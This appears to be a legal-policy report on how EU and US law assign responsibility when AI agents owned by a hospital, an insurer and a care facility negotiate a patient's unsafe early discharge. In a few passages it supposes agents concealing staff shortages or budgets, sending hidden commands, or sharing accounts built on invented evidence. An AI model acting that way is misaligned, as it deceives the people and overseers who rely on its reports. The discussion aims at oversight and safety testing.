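The hospital's agent is high-risk only if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. Since July 2026, AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation has not counted as a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health. The agent's maker might argue that this exclusion applies because the agent only frees beds sooner, but a wrong estimate of a patient's fitness could certainly endanger health. In the discharge case, however, the danger came from an agent that worked as designed, so a test based on failure might not cover it.

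The insurer's agent fits Annex III more easily. Point 5(a) covers AI used by public authorities or on their behalf to decide who is eligible for essential public services. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that these include healthcare. The insurer could not take its agent out of the high-risk class just by adding a human approver. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence that a system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already finished.

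In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) classified a real system that resembles the hospital's agent. It predicts each patient's remaining stay and risk of death or readmission to help intensive care coordinators decide which patients can move to another ward. The team, which included legal experts and engineers, could not tell whether the system was a medical device but concluded that point 5(a) covered it. The exemption for preparatory tools did not apply because the system profiles patients, even though it never suggests whom to move.

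If a regulator took the same view of the hospital's agent, the hospital would have the extra Annex III duties. That reading of point 5(a) is broad, because choosing a ward for someone already in treatment does not obviously decide whether they are eligible for healthcare.

Matching patients to beds is not listed in Annex III, so the facility probably has few duties under the Act. It must help its staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

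### Could the three agents count as one system?

One passage in the European Commission's draft could bring the facility's agent into the high-risk class. The Commission would classify several AI systems as one when they form part of a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless. The draft applies the same rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

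The three agents' messages jointly set the terms of one patient's discharge, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, and none of the three providers intended a common use. The passage fits a company that divides its own product much better than it fits independent owners who bargain. Even on the broader reading, the combined system would have no provider to assess it and no deployer to oversee it, because the draft covers only classification.

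*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic task is to list everything its agent can do to the outside world, rather than to classify the agent's architecture. The list for the facility's agent would include accepting a patient without night cover, which is harder to dismiss as mere scheduling.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products under Article 6(1). The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to the dates in the table. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

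Systems first sold or put into service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a private hospital could install a copy of an old agent in 2029 without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents built on language models may lose the exemption if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

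So none of the high-risk duties would apply if the patient fell in December 2026. To see what those duties would add, suppose the fall happens in 2029 and all three agents are new designs.

### What would Article 26 have caught?

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties, and the Omnibus did not change them. In the discharge case, these duties apply to the hospital and the insurer but not to the facility.

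A deployer must follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions had required a nurse to check any discharge before day 7, letting the agent agree to day 5 without that check would have been a breach, and the check might have prevented the fall. But if they only covered how to set limits, the hospital complied. The duty depends on what the provider foresaw, and a provider that tested its agent's terms one at a time may have written nothing about dangerous combinations of terms.

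Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control the data. The hospital controls the patient's record but not the offers that led its agent to give up day 7.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart does not prove they have done so. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

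Article 26 does not require a person to approve every decision. A nurse could oversee a hundred discharges a week by watching a screen of warnings, and might never see the agreement to discharge on day 5 unless the hospital had set a warning for early discharges without night cover.

The duty to monitor would have helped mainly after the fall. A deployer with reason to think its system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents, although medical devices have their own reporting rules. These steps could protect later patients, but the hospital and the insurer might not learn of the fall for weeks because it happened at the facility, the only owner with no such duty under the Act.

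Deployers must keep their systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). The hospital's log could show which offers its agent received and when it gave up day 7, but it would not show why the insurer's agent refused to pay for a nurse. The facility need not keep a log at all. A patient who first sees a lawyer after eight months may find that the logs are gone, unless another law required the owners to keep them longer.

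Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The insurer would therefore have to inform the patient, but the hospital would not if its agent was high-risk only as a medical device. The notice need not mention that the insurer's agent would bargain with two other agents, but it might still have led the patient to ask who would be there at night.

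The remaining duties have less bearing on the fall. According to *Article 26*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, employers must notify affected workers and their representatives, public authorities must check that the system is in an EU database, and all deployers must cooperate with regulators. If the hospital had told its nurses about the agent, one of them could have asked about night cover.

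### Assessing the risks and explaining the decision

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. For most kinds of Annex III system, this duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services. It also applies to some banks and insurers. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must also notify the authority of the results. Under the Omnibus, it can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.

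Of the insurer's duties under the Act, this assessment is probably the most likely to prevent the fall. In a careful assessment, the insurer would identify patients who leave hospital early and need help at night, and consider what happens when its agent refuses to fund that help. But the assessment concerns groups of people, whereas the duties in Article 26 also protect individuals while the system is in use, as Hummel and colleagues point out. It also covers only the insurer's use of its agent. The hospital knows more about falls, but would not need to make this assessment if its agent was high-risk only under Article 6(1). The Act does not require the owners to assess the negotiation together.

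After the fall, Article 86 would give the patient a right to an explanation from the insurer. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of most Annex III systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

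The insurer could explain why its agent refused to pay for a nurse. It could not explain why the hospital's agent accepted day 5, and Article 86 gives the patient no right to demand that explanation from the hospital or the facility. The three parties' explanations would matter most when read together, but the Act guarantees only the insurer's.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right it grants has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right probably has little practical effect before then.

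### When a deployer becomes a provider

Providers have heavier duties than deployers, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A deployer of a negotiating agent is most likely to become a provider by changing the agent's purpose. If the insurer bought a general agent for haggling over office supplies and told it to decide which patients get a nurse, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to test and document the agent for that use, which would give it a better chance to discover the danger than anything in Article 26.

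The original maker would have to help by sharing technical documents, known weaknesses and access for testing. It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The insurer would then have to meet a provider's duties without knowing the product as well as its maker does. But according to the European Commission, a disclaimer hidden in the terms of service would not exempt the maker from the high-risk rules if it advertised the agent for such decisions.

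The facility could also become a provider if it used its scheduling agent to judge whether patients were safe without a nurse. That might make the agent a medical device, and a high-risk one if an outside body had to assess it. If the facility used the agent only to fill beds, the high-risk rules would probably not apply, even though the patient would face the same danger.

Substantial modification is harder to recognise in agents that learn or adapt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* examines how to distinguish expected adaptation from a change large enough to trigger new duties. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

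Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of the AI models, tools and services it uses. The agreement must specify the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools available to the public are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. A deployer needs such an agreement only if it has become a provider.

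This rule assumes that the provider knows its suppliers, but as Srinivasan points out, a deployer may not know which other agents its own agent calls on. The rule also does not seem to cover the parties to a negotiation. The insurer's agent sent offers to the hospital's agent, but the insurer did not supply its agent as part of the hospital's system. The three owners could therefore let their agents bargain over patients without a written agreement under the Act about safety checks, shared logs or who stops the process.

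### Fines, but no damages

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, for somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. None of the money goes to the patient. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital or statutory insurer might pay nothing.

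The patient can complain to the national authority, but the Act contains no general right to damages. If the hospital never assigned anyone to oversee its agent, a court hearing a negligence claim could still treat that breach as evidence of carelessness. Some national laws go further. In Germany, breaching a law that protects individuals can itself be the basis for a claim, although it is unsettled which of the Act's duties count.

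Even then, the patient must show that the breach caused the fall. Deleting the logs after five months would break Article 26 but could not have caused a fall that had already happened. Compliance also does not prove that an owner took reasonable care. The facility can break none of the high-risk duties and still be negligent for admitting the patient without night cover.

### What data protection law adds

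The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to all three owners, whether or not their agents are high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Both the refusal to pay for a nurse and the early discharge seem to meet this test, and no person read the agreement before it took effect.

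Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. But a decision based on health data requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even when the decision is lawful, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. An organisation that makes such decisions must also tell people about them. The hospital and the facility could therefore have to give the patient notices that the AI Act does not require.

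Determining which owner made the decision is harder. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have bound the agency, and the bank could not have explained how the agency reached its score.

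The insurer in the discharge case might likewise argue that its agent only made an offer. But the facility's agent admitted the patient without a nurse because the insurer's agent refused to pay for one, so the facility's agent drew strongly on that refusal. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the refusal could count as a decision by the insurer. The hospital's concession on the date could also count as a decision by the hospital, because the transfer depended on it.

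An offer differs from a credit score because the other side can reject it, so a court might treat only the final agreement as the decision. But all three owners' agents had to accept that agreement, so each owner could say that the others had decided. That would reopen the gap that the Court closed in *SCHUFA*.

Compensation depends on who was a "controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. Organisations that determine this together are joint controllers, even without a formal arrangement. In December 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid app (C-683/21), the Court accepted that separate decisions can make organisations joint controllers if the decisions complement each other and each tangibly affects why and how the data is processed.

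The three owners had different aims, but they all sent the patient's data through the same exchange to arrange one transfer. They could well be joint controllers of that exchange, but probably not of everything before and after it. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, the hospital would not be responsible for how the insurer calculated its budget for nurses.

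Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, controllers involved in the same processing are each liable for the entire damage if they are responsible for any of it. Article 82(5) lets a controller that has paid recover the others' shares. These rules apply throughout the EU, so the patient would not depend on whether national tort law makes the owners jointly liable. An owner avoids liability only if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. That would be difficult for the insurer, whose refusal was one of the terms.

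The patient must still show that a breach of the GDPR caused the fall. If the owners had no legal basis for an automated decision, the patient could argue that a lawful process would have included a human reviewer who would have noticed the uncovered night. The owners could reply that a reviewer might have approved the same terms. Claims under Article 82 usually concern distress or misuse of data, so a court would also have to accept that a fall in a rehabilitation facility was damage caused by unlawful data processing.

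## How do medical device rules treat products from different makers that act together?

The EU AI Act assesses the three agents in the discharge case separately. Medical device law also starts with individual products, but it has rules for products that work together on one patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules, with detailed requirements for sensors, algorithms and pumps that together set an insulin dose. These rules cover only medical devices, and probably only one of the three agents is a device.

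### When does software count as a medical device?

In the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares, subject to checks by regulators. A wooden stick in an ice lolly is a food accessory, but an identical stick is a medical device if its maker sells it for holding down the tongue during an examination (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026, *Reaching the last mile?*).

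Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in individual patients. EU guidance excludes programs that only store, send or look up data. In *Snitem* (2017), a case about software that checks prescriptions, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program can be a device even if it never acts on the patient's body.

The facility's agent matches patients to free beds, which is an administrative task, and the insurer's agent decides what a public scheme will pay for. Neither purpose is medical, although refusing to pay for a nurse can harm a patient as much as a wrong diagnosis. The hospital's agent is different because it includes software that estimates whether a patient is fit to leave.

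Its maker might try to avoid the device rules by describing it as a tool for freeing beds. Such descriptions matter in practice. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots on offer in September 2024. None had approval from the EU, US or Australian device regulators, although 59% were named or described as medical experts, such as doctors or nurses.

If the hospital's agent is a device, its class depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A patient who breaks a hip in a fall usually needs an operation, so the hospital's agent probably belongs at least in class IIb. An outside "notified body" must assess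 any device in class IIa or above, and this requirement also makes the device high-risk under the AI Act.

US law defines devices in a similar way, but in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software. One exclusion covers administrative support for health care facilities, and the statute's examples include admissions, appointment schedules and eligibility for health benefits. The facility's agent fits this exclusion well. An insurer isn't a health care facility, but software that only decides what to pay for would rarely meet the definition of a device.

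Another exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exclusion.

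The hospital's agent doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because it agrees to a discharge date without recommending it to anyone. If its maker changed it to send a nurse a proposed date with reasons, it might not need FDA review, and US hospitals could then use it without any regulator examining it first. EU device law would still cover it, because that law includes software that only informs a clinical decision.

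### What EU law requires of a combination

Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the main EU law on medical devices, requires a manufacturer that designs a device to work with other products to make sure the whole combination is safe, including the connections between products. The device must also work with those products reliably and safely, and the instructions or label must state any restrictions on the combination.

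These duties can apply within a single agent. EU guidance lets a manufacturer treat a medical module as a device and leave the other modules outside device law. The maker of the hospital's agent might certify the part that estimates a patient's fitness to leave, but not the part that negotiates. This would be a poor place to draw the line, because the danger came from the negotiation. But because the two modules are meant to work together, the manufacturer would still have to show that the combination was safe. In the US, the FDA does not regulate the non-medical functions of such a product, but it may consider how they affect the medical function.

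It is less clear whether the insurer's and the facility's agents are part of the combination. The hospital's agent can't negotiate without them, but its manufacturer may not know which agents it will negotiate with. Another requirement fits better. Manufacturers must reduce, as far as possible, the risks of harmful interaction between their software and "the IT environment within which it operates and interacts". Agents that send offers to the hospital's agent seem to belong to that environment, whether or not they are medical devices themselves.

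On this reading, the manufacturer should have tested what its agent would give up under pressure from other agents. Such testing would protect the patient without requiring cooperation from the insurer or the facility. The manufacturer could object that the provision was written for problems such as incompatible operating systems, and that the hospital had chosen the agent's limits.

The same annex requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance". An agent built on a language model might agree to day 5 in one negotiation and day 7 in another for the same patient and opening offers. Its manufacturer would need to show that this variation stays within safe bounds, for example by adding fixed rules that the language model cannot override.

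Article 22 of the regulation applies to anyone who combines a device bearing the CE mark, which declares that it meets EU rules, with other products and markets the result as a system. The assembler must check that the products are compatible, follow their makers' instructions, give users the relevant information, validate its own work and declare in writing that it has done all this. According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, the assembler must also provide contact details and keep the declaration available for the longest record-keeping period that applies to any device in the system.

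If the combination includes a device without a CE mark, or doesn't suit the devices' original purposes, the law treats it as a new device. Whoever assembled it then has a manufacturer's duties for the whole system, even if other companies made every part.

In the discharge case, nobody markets the three agents as a system, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If a software company sold hospitals a discharge network with agents for insurers and rehabilitation facilities already connected, that company might be the assembler and have to check whether the agents' terms were safe together. Owners who connect their agents through a public message format avoid this duty because no company sells the connection.

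A hospital that builds its own agent has another way to avoid most of the device rules. The European Union exempts devices that health institutions make and use internally, on conditions that include proper quality management and a justification based on patients' needs. These devices must still meet the safety requirements in Annex I, which include the rules on combinations. It is also doubtful whether an agent that negotiates with other organisations counts as being used only internally.

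### Three products, one dose of insulin

Automated insulin dosing is the closest existing model for regulating decisions that separate products make together. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can make them unconscious. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Each part can come from a different company, and an error in any of them can harm the patient.

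New types of device in the US automatically start in class III, the strictest class. At the request of two manufacturers, the FDA instead put these three parts in class II: a Dexcom sensor in 2018, and a pump and an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care in 2019. Each type has a list of "special controls" that every product of that type must meet. Later manufacturers can take a simpler route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared a Medtronic algorithm this way. The algorithm has no user interface of its own and works through a compatible pump or app.

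The FDA published the controls in 2022 in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* and *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump*. "Controller" is the FDA's term for the dosing algorithm.

| Subject | Sensor (21 CFR 862.1355) | Dosing algorithm (21 CFR 862.1356) | Pump (21 CFR 880.5730) |
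|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Secure, reliable, real-time readings | Validated interface with authenticated partners | Validated interface with authenticated partners |
| Lost contact | No gaps long enough to defeat a connected device's purpose | Treatment must stay safe | Treatment must stay safe, for example at a preset rate |
| Log | No specific requirement | Commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and connections | The same events, and all drug delivery |
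| Coordination between makers | No specific requirement | Shared interface details, and a plan for complaints, incident reports and investigations | Shared interface details |

The sensor's controls set accuracy limits that other companies can rely on. For example, a sensor must never show more than 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre when the true value is below 70. An algorithm that acted on such a reading could order insulin for someone whose glucose was already dangerously low.

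The algorithm and the pump must also keep working safely when they receive data outside the specified range, and they need a safe fallback if they lose contact. In Omnipod 5, a commercial system, the algorithm switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a clearance record reproduced by Innolitics. The patient then receives no more than a preprogrammed background dose.

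The FDA lists being unable to trace a dosing error in a connected system as a risk to patients. It therefore requires manufacturers to keep logs long enough for others to audit the messages between devices. If a patient receives too much insulin, the logs should show whether the algorithm ordered that dose or the pump delivered more than the algorithm ordered.

The algorithm's manufacturer has the most responsibility for the combination. It must specify the performance it needs from connected sensors and pumps, and have a strategy for ensuring that they meet it. Normally, its algorithm may work only with types of sensor and pump that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, and the labelling must name the compatible products. The manufacturer must also have a plan for how it and the makers of the other parts will divide the handling of complaints, incident reports and investigations. The controls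 do not determine who must compensate an injured patient, so the companies have to settle that by contract or leave it to tort law.

Regulators disagree on how risky these systems are. EU law puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves, in its highest risk class.

### Would the insulin model have prevented the fall?

Insulin components have declared partners, so the algorithm's manufacturer knows which sensors and pumps it must support and can test them together before any patient uses them. The hospital's agent, however, might find a facility only that morning, by reading the public card of the facility's agent. A list of approved partners would allow testing in advance but leave the hospital with fewer beds to choose from. A single test would not be enough, because the facility could later replace the language model behind its agent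 without telling anyone.

Insulin dosing devices also exchange a much narrower range of messages. A sensor sends a number, and the pump can reject a command for an impossible dose. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can send almost anything, including conditions, arguments and hidden commands. Their owners could restrict them to a form with fixed fields for the discharge date, night cover and monitoring.

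A form alone would not have protected the patient, because each field would have held an acceptable answer. The software would also have to check the fields together, for example by refusing any discharge before day 7 unless the facility has confirmed night cover.

The hardest difference to remove between insulin components and negotiating agents is that the agents have opposing aims. A glucose sensor has no reason to report a false value to get a lower dose. Insulin components exchange whatever information the others need for safety, such as a low battery or an almost empty reservoir. But an insurer's agent has a reason to conceal how much the insurer would pay, and a facility's agent might keep quiet about a staff shortage to fill a bed. Regulators could require agents to disclose facts that affect safety, such as whether the facility has a nurse, while letting them keep bargaining positions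 secret, such as the insurer's budget.

The discharge case also differs in that none of the three agents controlled the other two the way the dosing algorithm controls the pump, so no manufacturer had the algorithm maker's duty to check the others.

The idea of a safe fallback transfers more easily. If the agents fail to agree, or one stops responding, the patient can stay in hospital. But in the discharge case, all three agents communicated without fault and reached an agreement, so a fallback triggered by lost contact would not have started. The fallback would have to start whenever a necessary confirmation was missing, just as an insulin algorithm records whether the pump has confirmed its command.

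The FDA can regulate every part of an insulin system because every part is a device. It could not impose the same controls on the insurer's and the facility's agents if they are not devices. But it could influence part of the negotiation by requiring the hospital's agent to agree to an early discharge only if the facility confirms night cover in a set format. The other owners would then have to supply the confirmation or lose the deal. Regulating the hospital's agent alone could therefore have prevented this fall.

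### Should regulators clear each agent or the whole network?

Medical AI researchers have raised a similar question about networks of hospital agents. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes that agents at different hospitals learn from each other's cases without exchanging patient records. For each case, an agent would share a general account of what it observed, which explanations it considered, what tests it ordered and whether it was right.

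One proposed network would connect AI agents at 15 academic medical centres that each see only a few patients with hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, a rare disease that doctors often mistake for other heart conditions. In a hypothetical example, one centre's agent learns to flag the disease when patients have both a thickened heart muscle and carpal tunnel syndrome. Another finds a link between nerve damage and signs of heart strain in blood tests. A primary care agent at a third centre uses both findings to flag the disease as a possibility in a new patient. The network has not been used to treat anyone.

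Li and colleagues ask whether each hospital's agent would need its own FDA clearance or whether regulators could assess the network as one system. They leave the question open, and both options have a serious weakness. If the FDA cleared each agent separately, an agent's reasoning could change the next day because of a case at another hospital. If it cleared the network, some organisation would have to apply for clearance and take responsibility for every hospital's contributions, and the network would change whenever a hospital joined.

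One possible compromise comes from insulin dosing, where regulators clear each component against a common standard and let manufacturers combine those that pass. That works because a laboratory can compare a sensor's reading with the true glucose level. No comparable measurement exists for the quality of a diagnostic lesson, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for evaluating what such a network adds. Mistakes could also spread, since an agent might share a convincing account based on evidence it had invented.

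The agents in this proposal cooperate to reach a diagnosis, whereas those in the discharge case bargain for competing owners, who have little reason to appoint one organisation to take responsibility for all of them. That makes it harder to get regulatory clearance for the whole network. It would be more practical to test the hospital's agent against many simulated insurers and facilities, including ones that conceal shortages or push for unsafe dates. These tests could show whether the agent ever gives up both night cover and a later date in the same negotiation, though they would not prove that every real negotiation was safe.

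### Planned changes to the software

A test result also goes out of date when someone changes the software. US law lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment.

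The maker of the hospital's agent might use such a plan to replace the underlying language model twice a year. The maker could promise to release a new version only if it refused every unsafe discharge in 1,000 simulated negotiations. The FDA would have to decide in advance whether those simulations were realistic enough.

But the plan would cover only the hospital's agent. If the insurer switched to a stronger model, the hospital's agent might start conceding more, even though nobody had changed its code. This kind of effect appeared in Anthropic's market experiments, where agents on a weaker model got worse prices from the same trading partners. A change control plan for a negotiating agent would therefore need to include regular tests against new versions of other companies' agents and a duty to suspend the agent if its concessions became unsafe.

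The network that Li and colleagues proposed would be harder to fit into a plan, because its agents would keep learning from cases that nobody could describe beforehand. A manufacturer could specify how it would check each new lesson, but not what the lesson would be. Requiring human reviewers to approve every lesson would make the network easier to regulate but slower to learn.

### Did the EU's 2026 reforms separate device law from the AI Act?

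So far, medical device rules have not addressed products from different makers that act together. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, which includes medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers instead add AI requirements to the product law.

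MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that the device industry wanted a single route through device law and did not get it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the final Digital Omnibus kept them in Section A. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may avoid high-risk status.

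The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) created a way to reduce duplication between the AI Act and product laws. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as certain AI Act duties. It may then limit those duties, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection. The manufacturer of the hospital's agent might, for example, be able to rely on its risk management under device law instead of repeating the work. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to limit the hospital's duties as a deployer under Article 26.

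A separate European Commission proposal (2025) to revise device law could have a much larger effect. It would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on the revision. As of early December 2026, the proposal was not yet law.

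If the move went ahead, Article 26 would stop applying to the hospital's agent, unless the agent was also high-risk under Annex III. The hospital's duties to assign oversight, monitor the agent and keep logs would then depend on whether lawmakers wrote equivalents into device law, which mainly regulates manufacturers. The insurer would keep its AI Act duties because its agent is high-risk for a different reason. The hospital could therefore end up with fewer duties over its agent than the insurer, even though it has more medical knowledge and the insurer only decides what to pay for.

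The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned after the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the warning is relevant to negotiating agents. A notified body that examines the hospital's agent may be the only outside expert to check how it behaves when another agent pushes for an earlier date.

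## Does human approval settle who is responsible?

Medical device rules mostly require software to be tested before anyone uses it. Human approval adds a check on each decision, because a named person must accept the outcome before it takes effect. The discharge case had no such step. If a nurse had been required to approve the transfer, the nurse might have stopped it, or might have missed the danger and been blamed for the fall.

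### What must an overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, which has its own duty to assign competent overseers.

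Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to do this. But a nurse who knows about the bias may still rely too much on the machine at the end of a long shift.

The Act doesn't specify how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For example, a checklist could include whether the hospital's nurse has a stop button, while in an experiment, testers could hide 50 unsafe discharges among ordinary ones and count how many the nurse stopped. The European Commission plans further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements.

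Article 14 requires human approval of individual decisions only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for example in policing and border control. No similar rule applies to decisions about medical care.

Like the Act's other duties, Article 14 covers one system at a time, so the hospital's overseer must understand the hospital's agent but need not know how the insurer's agent bargains or who works nights at the facility. In the discharge case, an overseer watching for malfunctions would have seen an agent working normally.

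### Refusals that only a clinician can make

Several US states go further for one kind of decision, an insurer's refusal to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. When an insurer refuses a request in writing, it must give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

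Seven more states passed related laws in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

| State | What the law requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only licensed health professionals may refuse care as medically unnecessary | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the initial review but can't be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
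| Alabama | AI can't make coverage decisions alone | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | A competent licensed professional must review and approve refusals based on medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve decisions against the patient | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Decisions against the patient must rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgment | 1 January 2027 |
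| Illinois | A person must review any decision to pay a claim at a lower billing code | 1 January 2028 |

If a law only stops AI from being the "sole basis" for a refusal, an insurer might argue that a clinician complies by glancing at the software's recommendation and signing it. Utah's and Arizona's laws require more. The American Medical Association reports that under Arizona's law, a medical director must individually review each refusal and exercise independent medical judgment.

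Suppose the discharge case happened in California and the insurer was a private health plan covered by the state's law. If the hospital had requested a night nurse and the insurer's agent had refused because it considered one medically unnecessary, the refusal would have broken the law. But the insurer could argue that its agent never judged whether a nurse was necessary and only declined to offer one during a negotiation. The law is written for cases where a provider makes a request and an insurer answers it, so it is harder to apply to an exchange of offers.

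A clinician's refusal could also be right when made but become dangerous an hour later if the agents change the plan. Suppose the agents were planning to discharge a patient on day 7, and the insurer's physician correctly decided that the patient would not need a night nurse. The agents might then move the discharge to day 5 and keep the physician's refusal. A qualified person would have reviewed the decision not to provide a nurse, as the law requires, but for a different discharge date.

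An older part of California's statute might have protected the patient better. When an insurer reviews care that is already under way, the care can't stop until the treating provider agrees to a plan that meets the patient's medical needs. If the insurer's push for an earlier discharge counted as such a review, someone who knew the patient would have had to consider the nights after day 5. This would have helped only if the hospital had not let its agent agree to the plan on the clinician's behalf.

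These laws also focus on refusals and leave approvals largely to software. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) expressly allows AI to help with expedited approvals. That makes sense when the main risk is that a patient goes without care. In the discharge case, though, the hospital's agreement to release the patient early and the facility's agreement to admit the patient both contributed to the danger. The state laws on insurers' decisions would not have required a clinician to review either agreement.

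### Singapore's approach to oversight

Singapore's guidance on AI agents starts from the risk of an action, whether the agent is granting or refusing something. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, and at the third, only for critical ones. At the loosest, the agent works alone and people may check its actions afterwards.

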